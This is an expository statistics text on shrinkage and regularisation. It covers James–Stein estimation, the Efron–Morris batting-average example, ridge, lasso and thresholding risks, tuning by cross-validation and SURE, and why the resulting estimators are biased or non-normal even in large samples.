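Francis Galton knew in the 1880s that the regression line for predicting one variable from another can be very different from the line for the reverse prediction. Noise spreads the observations out more than the true means, so the line for predicting a true mean $\theta$ from its observation usually has a slope below 1.

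The numerator of $\beta$ contains the unknown means, but it has the same expected value as $V-(k-1)$, where $V = \sum(X_i-\bar X)^2$. That suggests estimating the slope by $1-(k-1)/V$. A slightly smaller constant, $k-3$, has lower risk, and gives the version of the James–Stein estimator that shrinks toward the average of the observations:

$$\hat\theta_i = \bar X + \Big(1-\frac{k-3}{V}\Big)(X_i-\bar X).$$

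This version needs at least four means, because the analyst has used the data to estimate the centre as well.

The picture also explains why shrinkage fails to help with one or two means. A least-squares line passes exactly through one or two points, so the two regression lines agree at the observed values and there is nothing to correct. Stigler turned the argument into a full proof. For estimates on a line through zero, the total squared error equals the smallest error any such line could achieve plus a penalty proportional to the squared gap between the line's slope and the ideal slope. The unshrunk estimates have a slope of 1. Stigler proved that the slope estimated by shrinkage is always closer to the ideal than 1 is, on a suitably weighted average, so shrinkage has a smaller expected error.

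### Eighteen baseball players

Few practitioners adopted the James–Stein estimator in its first decade. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) report that Tukey told a 1972 meeting that the savings would not exceed ten per cent in practice. Their reply included what became the standard example, which used 45 early at-bats from each of 18 major league players in the 1970 season to predict the player's batting average (hits divided by at-bats) over the rest of the season.

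The variance of a batting average depends on the player's true ability, so Efron and Morris first transformed each average $y$ to $\sqrt{45}\,\arcsin(2y-1)$, which has a variance close to 1 for every player. On this scale the 18 values average −3.32, and their squared distances from that average sum to $V = 18.96$. If all 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a sum of about 17. So nearly all of the early differences between players could have been luck, and the multiplier is small:

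$$1-\frac{15}{18.96} = 0.209.$$

Roberto Clemente had the best start, with a batting average of .400, or −1.35 on the transformed scale. Keeping 0.209 of his distance from the group average gives an estimate of −2.91, or .290 as a batting average. Thurman Munson's estimate rises from .178 to .244.

Efron and Morris treated the rest of the season as the truth. On the transformed scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, compared with 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. Shrinkage did better for 15 of the 18 players. The later results also let us compute the line that Stigler could only imagine. The ideal slope for these players, calculated from Efron and Morris's table, was about 0.19. The James–Stein formula gave a very close multiplier of 0.209 using only the first 45 at-bats.

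Those numbers show that Tukey's ten per cent is wrong for this example, but most of the improvement came from ignoring the early records. Predicting the group average for everyone would have given an error of 5.66, again using the table's values, so using the individual averages reduced the error by only another 0.65. The benefit also depends on the method. *Learning from a lot* (2017) describes a reanalysis by Van Houwelingen that estimated a separate variance for each player from his own 45 at-bats. There, shrinkage reduced the mean squared error only slightly and moved the extreme players' estimates too far toward the group average.

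### The cost to a single player

Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season. The raw average of .400 missed by 54 points and the shrunken one by 56, so shrinkage made his estimate slightly worse. Stein's theorem allows this because it concerns only the total error across all the means. Stein remarked in his 1956 paper that if an analyst cares about just one mean, the other means cannot make the task easier.

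He also worked out that the risk of a single component can be about $k/4$ times that of the unbiased estimate, where $k$ is the number of means. Suppose the guess is zero for all 100 means, and 99 of them are zero but the last is 10. The squares of the observations sum to about 200, so the formula roughly halves every observation. The estimate of the last mean is then about 5, with a squared error of about 25, while the unbiased estimate has an expected squared error of 1. The other 99 each have a risk of about 0.25 instead of 1. The total risk is about 50 instead of 100, and half of it comes from the last mean.

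Efron and Morris knew this and deliberately included Clemente as a hard case. The chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* tests it by simulating 90 at-bats for each of 18 players 1,000 times, using rest-of-season averages as the true abilities. The James–Stein estimates had a total squared error of 0.0235, against 0.0384 for the raw averages. Shrinkage made the estimates worse for four players, the two best and the two worst. For Clemente, the typical error rose from 49 points to 77, and all 1,000 shrunken estimates fell below his true .346. The chapter compares the batters to 18 new cancer drugs. If one drug were far better than the others, shrinkage would hide part of its advantage.

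The usual remedy is a *limited-translation* rule, which shrinks each observation as James–Stein does, but by no more than a set number of standard errors. For the baseball players, Efron and Morris used a limit of 0.68 standard errors. This reduced the largest possible risk for a single component from 4.60 to 1.52, while keeping 80 per cent of the savings over the unbiased estimator. James–Stein had moved Clemente's average by 1.56 standard errors. With the limit, his estimate was .351, five points from the truth.

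The limit helped Clemente because his good start reflected real ability. It hurt Munson, whose poor start was mostly bad luck, since he went on to hit .316. The limit kept his estimate down at .218 and raised his error, already the largest of the 18, from 1.08 to 1.49 on the transformed scale. No rule based only on 45 at-bats can distinguish the two cases. Someone who followed baseball could have, because Clemente had been among the best hitters for years. When such knowledge is available, leaving him out of a pool with 17 ordinary hitters is a better remedy than the limit.

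### Unequal information and a later season

Efron and Morris picked players with exactly 45 at-bats because the James–Stein formula requires equal variances, which real data rarely have. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) therefore replaces the classical formula, which also assumes independence, with adapted versions that it builds and evaluates using Stein's unbiased estimate of risk. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) also uses the James–Stein name and idea, but not the formula, to train AI models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

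When observations have unequal variances, it makes sense to shrink the noisier ones more. Efron and Morris did this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate had 29.3 per cent more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30.4 points, and shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5 per cent. The estimate for the next city, at 21.4 per cent with a standard error of 3.9 points, fell only to 19.2 per cent, so it ranked above the first.

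Nobody knew the true rates in those cities, so there was no way to check the estimates. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, went back to baseball for a larger test with unequal variances. He used records from the first three months of the 2005 season to predict batting over the last three, for every player with more than ten at-bats in each half. From each method's squared error he subtracted the part due to luck in the second half, which no forecaster could have avoided, and divided the result by the same figure for the naive method of repeating a player's first-half average. A score below 1 is therefore an improvement on the unbiased estimate:

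| Method | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own first-half average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group average for everyone | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| James–Stein, adapted to unequal variances | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Empirical Bayes, normal prior fitted by maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Empirical Bayes, no assumed shape for the prior | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

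The naive method had the largest error in every column. With all players together, the James–Stein estimator nearly halved the naive method's error, and the most flexible empirical Bayes method did slightly better.

The normal empirical Bayes method did badly on the full set because the players fall into two groups. Pitchers hit .153 on average in the first half and everyone else hit .255. Pitchers also bat much less often, and the method gives more weight to players with many at-bats, so its estimate of the spread of ability in the league came mostly from regular hitters. Their averages lie close together, so the estimate was too low and the method shrank nearly everyone to almost the same value. Among pitchers alone, where a single normal distribution fits well, it had the lowest error of all the methods.

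Once Brown separated the two groups, shrinkage had little or no advantage over predicting the group average. The James–Stein score, where lower is better, was 0.019 lower for non-pitchers and 0.037 higher for pitchers. His simulations suggest that differences of this size could easily change from season to season, and that the only certain result is that the naive method is worse. A player's own record was also more useful when it was longer. When Brown predicted from a single month, the group average scored 0.250 and James–Stein 0.218. When he predicted the last month from the first five, for non-pitchers only, the group average scored 0.955, hardly better than the naive method, while James–Stein scored 0.808.

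## How do machine learning methods introduce bias and choose its amount?

The James–Stein formula pulls finished estimates toward a guess. Most machine learning methods apply this pull while fitting the model. Each has at least one *tuning parameter*, a number that sets how strong the pull is, and analysts usually use the data to choose it.

### Ridge regression

When features are strongly correlated, least squares has trouble separating their effects, and its coefficients can be huge and opposite in sign. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed adding a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

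$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^{\mathsf T}\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

The tuning parameter is the penalty weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows the coefficients shrink toward zero.

Take two features with a correlation of 0.9, each centred at zero and scaled so that its squares sum to 1. The cases vary a lot along the sum of the two features and very little along their difference. The *singular values* $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the feature table measure this spread, and here $d_1^2 = 1.9$ and $d_2^2 = 0.1$. Ridge multiplies the least-squares fit in direction $j$ by

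$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda},$$

a factor that *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge keeps 95 per cent of the fit along the sum but only half of the fit along the difference. So most of the shrinkage falls where the data are least informative. The total variance of the coefficients drops from $10.5\sigma^2$ to $3.0\sigma^2$. In exchange, ridge adds a quarter of the squared true coefficient along the difference, plus a much smaller share of the one along the sum. If the sum's share is negligible, ridge has the lower total error unless the true coefficient along the difference is larger than about $5.5\sigma$.

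The algebra is simplest when the features are *orthonormal*, meaning uncorrelated and with squares that sum to 1. Every factor is then $1/(1+\lambda)$. Each of the $p$ least-squares coefficients has variance $\sigma^2$, so the total squared error of the ridge coefficients is

$$\frac{p\sigma^2 + \lambda^2\|\beta\|^2}{(1+\lambda)^2},$$

where $\|\beta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is

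$$\frac{2(\lambda\|\beta\|^2 - p\sigma^2)}{(1+\lambda)^3}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this equals $-2p\sigma^2$, which is negative whatever the true coefficients are, so a small enough penalty always lowers the error. The error is smallest where the derivative is zero, at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2},$$

the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient. This gives the same multiplier as the best one for a single mean, with the average squared coefficient in place of $\theta^2$.

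Hoerl and Kennard proved the result for correlated features as well. If $\alpha_j$ is the true coefficient in direction $j$, the derivative of the total error is

$$2\sum_j \frac{d_j^2(\lambda\alpha_j^2-\sigma^2)}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^3},$$

which is negative as long as $\lambda$ is below $\sigma^2$ divided by the largest $\alpha_j^2$. They acknowledged that this bound depends on the unknown coefficients, and that no fixed penalty helps for every possible truth. Their answer was that real coefficients are never unlimited in size, so an analyst who knows the subject can find a penalty that helps. Casella (1980), in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation*, describes a different answer, which builds on Stein's work. Strawderman and Thisted had developed classes of ridge estimators that dominate least squares.

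*Designing for Prediction* (2026) uses $\lambda^*$ to plan studies before any outcomes exist. It treats the coefficients of standardised features as random draws with mean zero and equal variance, so the analyst only has to guess the share $R^2$ of the outcome's variation that the features explain. The best penalty for $p$ features is then $p(1-R^2)/R^2$. If the eleven features in the job-training data truly explained 6 per cent of the variation in earnings, the penalty would be about 172. With 445 people and uncorrelated features, ridge would shrink each coefficient to 72 per cent of its least-squares value. The true share is probably below 6 per cent because least squares overfits, so the best penalty is probably higher.

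### Soft and hard thresholding

Ridge makes coefficients smaller but almost never exactly zero. The *lasso* replaces the squared coefficients in the penalty with their absolute values. With orthonormal features, and with the penalty written as $2\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$, it turns each least-squares coefficient $X$ into

$$\mathrm{sign}(X)\,\max(|X|-\lambda,\;0).$$

This is *soft thresholding*, which moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount $\lambda$ and sets any coefficient smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude to zero. Ridge shrinks each coefficient in proportion to its size, so nonzero coefficients get smaller but don't reach zero.

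*Hard thresholding* keeps $X$ unchanged if $|X|$ is above $\lambda$ and otherwise replaces it with zero. Economists call this a *pretest* estimator because it is the same as testing each coefficient and dropping the insignificant ones. With a standard error of 1 and the usual 5 per cent test, $\lambda$ is 1.96.

Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, give formulas for the risk of all three methods when $X$ is normal. With a variance of 1, so that the unshrunk estimate always has a risk of 1, the formulas produce these values:

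| True mean | Ridge, $\lambda=1$ | Soft thresholding, $\lambda=1$ | Hard thresholding, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 1.02 |

Ridge with $\lambda=1$ halves each estimate, and its risk has no upper limit. The lasso's bias never exceeds $\lambda$, which keeps its risk below $1+\lambda^2$. Hard thresholding has almost no bias for large means, but its risk is high when the true mean is near the threshold, because a small change in $X$ can then switch the estimate between about 2 and exactly 0.

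That instability is one reason analysts often prefer continuous shrinkage to selecting a subset of features, according to *Ridge Regression and Provable Deterministic Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2018), which cites Breiman. The lasso both shrinks and selects, but it can't keep more features than there are cases.

### Trees, forests and early stopping

A regression tree splits the cases on one feature at a time, for example into people with earlier earnings above and below 5,000 dollars. For each case, it predicts the average outcome in the final group that case falls into, called a *leaf*. As with nearest neighbours, bias arises because the average includes cases unlike the one being predicted.

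Suppose the true function is $f(x) = x$, there are 750 cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise variance is 1. With leaves of equal width $w$, the squared bias averages $w^2/12$ and the variance is $1/(750w)$. Twenty leaves give a total error of 0.027 and two leaves give 0.024, while five leaves give 0.010, the lowest possible. With eight times as many cases, the best number of leaves would be ten. (Real trees also choose where to split by looking at the outcomes, which adds variance that this calculation leaves out.)

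Analysts can set a minimum leaf size, or they can grow a large tree and *prune* it by merging leaves. Consider two neighbouring leaves with $m$ cases each, whose true averages differ by $\Delta$. Merging them adds $\Delta^2/4$ of squared bias and removes $\sigma^2/(2m)$ of variance, so it improves predictions exactly when

$$|\Delta| < \sqrt{2\sigma^2/m}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of the difference between the two leaf averages, so this is the same rule as for dropping a weak feature. Since $\Delta$ is unknown, pruning methods set a fixed penalty per leaf, which is the tuning parameter, and remove any branch that improves the fit by less than the penalty for its extra leaves.

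A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data and usually with a random subset of features available at each split. If each of $B$ trees has variance $v$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average has variance

$$\rho v + \frac{(1-\rho)v}{B}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, averaging five hundred trees reduces the variance to about 30 per cent of a single tree's. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, because every tree has the same expected prediction. Forests therefore usually contain deep trees with small leaves, which have low bias and high variance. The remaining bias comes from the leaves and from the random restrictions on each tree. These restrictions lower $\rho$ but can make individual trees worse.

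Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient descent, which starts from some initial coefficients and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the training error. Stopping before the error reaches its minimum is another form of shrinkage. For a linear regression that starts from zero with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining gap to least squares in direction $j$ by $1-\eta d_j^2$. After $t$ steps, the fit is

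$$1-(1-\eta d_j^2)^t$$

times the least-squares fit. In the example with two correlated features and $\eta = 0.5$, fourteen steps recover practically all of the fit along the sum and 51 per cent of the fit along the difference. Ridge with $\lambda = 0.1$ gave 95 and 50 per cent. The number of steps does the same job as the penalty, and analysts commonly stop when the error on held-out data stops falling.

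### Cross-validation

Every tuning parameter raises the problem that Hoerl and Kennard faced, since its best value depends on the unknown truth. The most common solution is *cross-validation*. With the job-training data, five-fold cross-validation of a ridge penalty would work like this:

1. Divide the 445 people at random into five groups, or *folds*, of 89.
2. Set the first fold aside, fit a ridge regression to the other 356 people for each candidate penalty, and record the squared errors of each fit on the 89.
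3. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside in turn, so that every person has a prediction from a fit that did not use their outcome.
4. Average the 445 squared errors for each penalty, pick the penalty with the lowest average, and refit with that penalty to all 445 people.

The expected score, like the expected squared error on any new case, is the noise variance plus the risk, here for a fit to 356 people. The noise variance is the same for every penalty, so on average the scores rank the penalties correctly for a sample of that size. With standardised features, the best ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, regardless of sample size, so it hardly changes when the final fit uses more people. The best number of leaves in a tree grows with the sample, however, so cross-validation tends to select slightly too few. The lowest score is also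 too optimistic as an estimate of prediction error, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers.

Cross-validation chooses an amount of bias that works well on average, which may be wrong for a particular case. Athey and Imbens make this point about studies that compare people just above and just below a cut-off. In Chicago in the late 1990s, third graders who scored below 2.75 on either a reading or a mathematics test had to attend summer school. Estimating its effect requires the expected later score at the cut-off, approached from each side. Athey and Imbens fit a line on each side, using pupils within 0.57 points of the cut-off, and find that summer school raised mathematics scores by 0.18 standard deviations. Comparing simple averages for the same pupils gives −0.15, because those who had to attend were weaker to begin with. Standard cross-validation would choose the width of this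 range to fit the whole curve well, but only the error at the cut-off matters.

### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

The second method needs no held-out data, but it assumes normal errors with a known variance. Suppose there are $k$ observations $X_i$ with means $\theta_i$ and variance 1, and the estimate of $\theta_i$ is $m(X_i)$. Writing the error as $(m(X_i) - X_i) + (X_i - \theta_i)$ and squaring it gives one term that the analyst can compute, one that averages 1, and a cross term that contains $\theta_i$. Stein's lemma removes $\theta_i$ from the cross term, as it did in the James–Stein proof. This leaves Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE:

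$$\frac1k\sum_i \big(m(X_i)-X_i\big)^2 + \frac2k\sum_i m'(X_i) - 1.$$

The first part measures how far the method moves the observations, and the second increases with how closely the estimates follow the noise. The second part is $2/(1+\lambda)$ for ridge and twice the share of nonzero estimates for the lasso. Hard thresholding jumps at $\pm\lambda$, so it has no derivative there, and Abadie and Kasy add a term that depends on the density of observations near these points.

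For ridge, the multiplier that minimises SURE is $1-k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared observations. The James–Stein formula uses $k-2$ instead of $k$, so it is almost the same as ridge regression with a penalty chosen from the data.

Suppose we have ten observations: 0.1, −0.3, 0.5, −0.6, 0.8, −0.9, 1.1, −1.4, 3.5 and −4.0. For the lasso, SURE is 1 without a penalty and 0.34 at $\lambda=0.9$, reaches its minimum of 0.30 at $\lambda=1.1$, and rises to 0.73 at $\lambda=2$. For ridge, the minimum is 0.70, because a multiplier small enough for the eight small observations would shrink the two large ones too much. These risk estimates are very noisy with only ten observations.

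### Ridge, lasso or pretest?

The example suggests that the best method depends on how the true values are distributed. *Choosing Among Regularized Estimators in Empirical Economics* (Abadie and Kasy, 2019) works this out in general. For any set of true means, the ideal curve maps an observation $x$ to the average true mean of observations equal to $x$. The risk of any other curve is the ideal curve's risk plus the average squared distance between the two. Ridge is a straight line, the lasso is a line with a flat stretch in the middle, and hard thresholding has two jumps. The best of the three is therefore the one closest to the ideal curve.

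In their simulations, some share of the true means are exactly zero and the rest follow a normal distribution. The results below are for 1,000 means, with the tuning parameter chosen by SURE. The last column shows results for a flexible empirical Bayes method that estimates the ideal curve directly. Without shrinkage, the risk is 1.

| True means | Ridge | Lasso | Pretest | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
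| No zeros; mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Half zeros; the rest mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Three-quarters zeros; the rest mean 4, standard deviation 6 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 95 per cent zeros; the rest mean 4, standard deviation 6 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Of the first three methods, ridge performs best when few true values are zero. The pretest performs best when many are zero and most of the others are far from zero, so the two groups can be told apart in the data. The lasso performs best in intermediate cases and is never much worse than the best method, which Abadie and Kasy think may explain its popularity.

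In the first row, ridge with the best possible penalty has a risk of exactly 0.80. SURE reached 0.80 with 50 means. Cross-validation with four observations per mean reached 0.83 with 50 means and 0.81 with 1,000. The empirical Bayes method needed more data, and its risk was 0.94 with 50 means.

Abadie and Kasy also proved that, as the number of means grows, the risk with data-driven tuning approaches the risk with ideal tuning. The theorem covers both SURE and cross-validation under mild conditions, and the convergence is uniform, meaning it is equally fast for all the distributions of true means they consider. Leeb and Pötscher showed that no method can estimate the risk of such estimators uniformly well when the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows. The two results are compatible because it takes many parameters to show how true values are distributed. The job-training regression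 has only eleven features, which is closer to Leeb and Pötscher's setting, so there is less reason to trust data-driven tuning there than in a study of hundreds of effects.

Three applications to published economic data fit the pattern. The first is about how an extra year of childhood in each American commuting zone affects later income. There is no reason for any of these effects to be exactly zero, and ridge had the lowest estimated risk, at 0.29, compared with 0.31 for the lasso and 0.41 for the pretest, which set every effect to zero. Ridge shrank each estimate to 29 per cent of its original size.

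The second application uses 214 estimates of how arms makers' share prices reacted when conflicts intensified in countries under an arms embargo. Companies that obey the embargo should show no gain, so many of the true effects are plausibly zero. The pretest did best, with a threshold of 2.39, but its estimated risk was negative, which is impossible for a true risk. Abadie and Kasy suggest that the cause could be sampling error, a poor estimate of how densely the observations cluster, or errors that are not normal. This makes the ranking of the methods less certain.

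In the third study, a wage regression with 63 coefficients, the lasso had the lowest estimated risk and set about 24 per cent of the coefficients to zero. A few coefficients were so large that ridge could hardly shrink the estimates without greatly increasing the error, and its estimated risk was 0.996. All of these risk figures are SURE values, since nobody knows the true effects. They are averages over all the effects in a study, so they don't show which method is best for any one neighbourhood or company.

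### Past experiments and language models

Technology companies run thousands of experiments on their products, and an analyst could shrink a new result toward an old one. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, work out how far. If the new estimate has variance $V_A$, and the old one has variance $V_B$ and differs from the new effect by $\epsilon$ on average, the best weight on the old estimate is

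$$\frac{V_A}{\epsilon^2+V_A+V_B}.$$

With $V_A = 1$, $V_B = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the weight is two-thirds and the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.33. With $\epsilon = 3$, the weight is 0.10 and the error falls only to 0.90. Borrowing always helps if the analyst knows $\epsilon$, but in practice the analyst must estimate it. Because there is only one new effect, Stein's theorem does not guarantee an improvement, and borrowing can make the estimate worse when past experiments differ a lot from the new one. One of the three practical methods in the paper therefore borrows only after a statistical test finds that the difference is small.

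A similar rule appears in the training of language models. In one common method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or −1, and training reinforces the answers that score above the model's expected reward on that problem. The average reward is an unbiased estimate of this expected reward, but with four answers its variance can be as high as 0.25. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the average toward a separate model's prediction of the expected reward. The best weight on the average is $\Delta^2/(\Delta^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the prediction's error and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the average. This is the same formula as the best multiplier for a single mean, except that the shrinkage is toward the prediction instead of zero.

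Since $\Delta$ is unknown, the method estimates $\Delta^2$ as the squared gap between the average and the prediction, minus 0.25 for noise, or as zero if the result is negative. If the prediction is 0.2 and three of four answers are right, the average is 0.5. The gap is small enough to be noise, so the estimate stays at 0.2. If all four are wrong, the average is −1, its weight is 0.83, and the estimate is −0.79. When the average and the prediction disagree, the system can also ask for more answers before settling on an estimate. On six sets of mathematics problems, shrinkage and extra answers together led to faster learning than two standard methods that use only the average, and final performance was over 10 per cent better on some sets.

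## Why are the resulting estimates not normal and centred, even in large samples?

The 1.96 interval requires an estimator to be roughly normal and centred on the truth. An estimator tuned for low prediction error may never meet these conditions. Even where a theorem guarantees both in the limit, the estimator may still not be close to normal or centred at the sample size an analyst has.

### Bias that keeps pace with the standard error

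Kernel regression predicts the outcome at $x$ by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases. Its tuning parameter is the *bandwidth* $h$, which sets how far away a case can be and still count. If the true curve is smooth and $x$ is not at the edge of the data, the bias is roughly proportional to $h^2$, and the number of cases in the average is proportional to $nh$. The expected squared error of the fitted curve at $x$ is then about

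$$Ah^4 + \frac{B}{nh},$$

where $A$ depends on how sharply the curve bends and $B$ on the noise and on how densely the cases lie. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by $h$ gives

$$4Ah^4 = \frac{B}{nh}.$$

At the best bandwidth, the squared bias is a quarter of the variance, so the bias is half a standard deviation. This ratio does not depend on $A$, $B$ or $n$. With more data the best bandwidth gets narrower, and the bias and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to $n^{-2/5}$.

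The nearest-neighbour example had a true curve of $x^2$ and a noise variance of 9. Suppose there are now $n$ cases per unit of $x$ instead of one, and the analyst averages everything within $h$ of zero. The bias is $h^2/3$ and the variance is $9/(2nh)$:

| Cases per unit of $x$ | Best bandwidth | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 92% |
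| 32,000 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 92% |
| 1,024,000 | 0.10 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | 92% |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If a normal estimate has a bias of $b$ standard deviations, the usual interval contains the truth with probability

$$\Phi(1.96-b) - \Phi(-1.96-b),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $b = 0.5$ this is 92 per cent, for $b=1$ it is 83 per cent, and for $b = 2$ it is 48 per cent.

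Missing the truth 8 per cent of the time instead of 5 is tolerable. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, show that for estimators with this rate of convergence, replacing 1.96 with 2.18 restores 95 per cent coverage, provided the analyst picks the bandwidth that minimises the worst-case squared error. But cross-validation picks one bandwidth for the whole curve, so at a point where the curve bends twice as sharply as is typical, the bias is one standard deviation and coverage drops to 83 per cent.

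The problem can be much worse at the edge of the data. In the Chicago summer-school study, the simple averages gave an effect of −0.15 and the fitted lines gave 0.18. Athey and Imbens report a standard error of 0.02 for both, so the confidence interval from the simple averages runs from about −0.19 to −0.11. If the fitted-line estimate is close to right, the simple-average estimate is off by about sixteen standard errors, and an analyst could not detect this from its standard error.

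### A lump of probability at zero

A kernel average is at least roughly normal, because it is a sum over many cases. Thresholding destroys the normal shape as well. Pötscher and Leeb (2007), in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, work out the distributions exactly for a simple case. There are $n$ independent normal observations with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the analyst replaces the sample mean by zero if it lies within $\eta$ of zero. The probability of an estimate of exactly zero is

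$$P(\hat\theta = 0) = \Phi\big(\sqrt n(\eta-\theta)\big) - \Phi\big(\sqrt n(-\eta-\theta)\big),$$

which is just the probability that a normal variable with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$ lands between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. It is the same for hard thresholding and for the lasso.

With $n=100$, a threshold of 0.2 and a true mean of 0.15, the standard error is 0.1, so the threshold is close to that of a 5 per cent test. The formula gives a probability of $\Phi(0.5)-\Phi(-3.5)$, or 69 per cent, that the estimate is zero. In almost all the other samples, the sample mean is above 0.2 and hard thresholding does not change it. The estimate is therefore either zero or more than 0.2 from zero, and never in the gap that contains the true mean. The lasso fills this gap by moving the sample means that pass the threshold 0.2 closer to zero, but its estimate then exceeds the true mean in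 only 2 per cent of samples.

An analyst who ignored all this might report the hard-thresholding estimate plus or minus 0.196. The coverage of that interval depends heavily on the truth:

| True mean | Probability of exactly zero | Coverage of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 69% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.30 | 16% | 82% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 95% |

Coverage falls sharply as the true mean rises from 0.15 to 0.20 because an interval centred on zero extends only to 0.196. The analyst cannot know which row applies, because the true mean is what they are trying to estimate.

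More data doesn't help if the threshold stays at two standard errors. With a million observations the threshold is 0.002, and a true mean of 0.0015 again gives an estimate of exactly zero 69 per cent of the time. The range of true means that cause the problem gets narrower, but within it the distribution of the estimates has the same shape as with 100 observations.

### What the lasso converges to

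Regression features are usually correlated, so the lasso cannot be computed by thresholding each coefficient separately. Knight and Fu (2000), in *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators*, found the lasso's large-sample limit for a fixed number of features. They write the penalty as $\lambda_n\sum_j|\beta_j|$ and let $\lambda_n/\sqrt n$ approach a constant $\lambda_0$.

Consider a candidate coefficient $\beta_j + u_j/\sqrt n$, so that $u_j$ measures its distance from the truth in units of $1/\sqrt n$. Compared with the true coefficient, its penalty differs by

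$$\lambda_n\big(|\beta_j + u_j/\sqrt n| - |\beta_j|\big).$$

If $\beta_j$ is not zero, the absolute value is a straight line nearby, and the difference approaches $\lambda_0 u_j$ times the sign of $\beta_j$. If $\beta_j$ is zero, the candidate sits at the kink of the absolute value, and the difference approaches $\lambda_0|u_j|$. The scaled error $\sqrt n(\hat\beta-\beta)$ therefore converges to the $u$ that minimises

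$$-2u^{\mathsf T}W + u^{\mathsf T}Cu + \lambda_0\Big(\sum_{\beta_j\neq0}u_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j) + \sum_{\beta_j=0}|u_j|\Big),$$

where $C$ is the limit of $X^{\mathsf T}X/n$ and $W$ is normal with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2C$.

With a single feature, $C=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda_0=2$, the limit depends on the true coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, the limit is $W-1$, which is normal but centred one standard deviation too low, so the usual 95 per cent interval contains the true value 83 per cent of the time. If the coefficient is zero, the limit is $W$ soft-thresholded at 1, which is not normal because it equals exactly zero 68 per cent of the time.

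Knight and Fu also work through a regression on $x$ and $x^2$, where $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two features have a correlation of 0.97, and only $x$ has a true effect, which is positive. Without a penalty, each scaled coefficient error has a variance of $16\sigma^2$. With $\lambda_0=\sigma$, the variance for $x$ falls to $5.8\sigma^2$ and the bias is $-1.9\sigma$, giving a mean squared error of $9.5\sigma^2$. For $x^2$ the mean squared error is $7.3\sigma^2$. The penalty greatly reduces the mean squared error of both estimates, but the estimate for $x$ is off centre by 0.8 standard deviations, and the estimate for $x^2$ is exactly zero in 52.5 per cent of samples and practically never negative.

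Robert Tibshirani, who introduced the lasso in 1996, proposed an approximate standard error for it. Knight and Fu point out that this standard error is zero whenever the estimate is zero. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.15, a confidence interval based on it would shrink to the single point zero in 69 per cent of samples, so it could contain the true mean in at most 31 per cent.

Their theorem also covers ridge regression. When the ridge penalty grows like $\sqrt n$, the limit is normal with the same variance as least squares, but its centre is $-\lambda_0C^{-1}\beta$. Ridge therefore seems to add bias without reducing variance. Knight and Fu call this perspective somewhat unfair to ridge, and they give a second theorem in which the true coefficients are of size $1/\sqrt n$. In that setting the penalty can be larger and does lower the variance, and a well-chosen penalty can bring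 the total prediction error below that of least squares.

### Hodges' estimator

The two theorems about ridge give different results because they make different assumptions about the true coefficients. The first holds the coefficients fixed as the sample grows, which gives a *pointwise* limit. The approximation is then good once the sample is large enough, but how large it must be can depend on the true coefficients. With a *uniform* limit, a single sample size is enough for all possible coefficients. Someone who has 10,000 observations and doesn't know the true coefficients needs a uniform limit.

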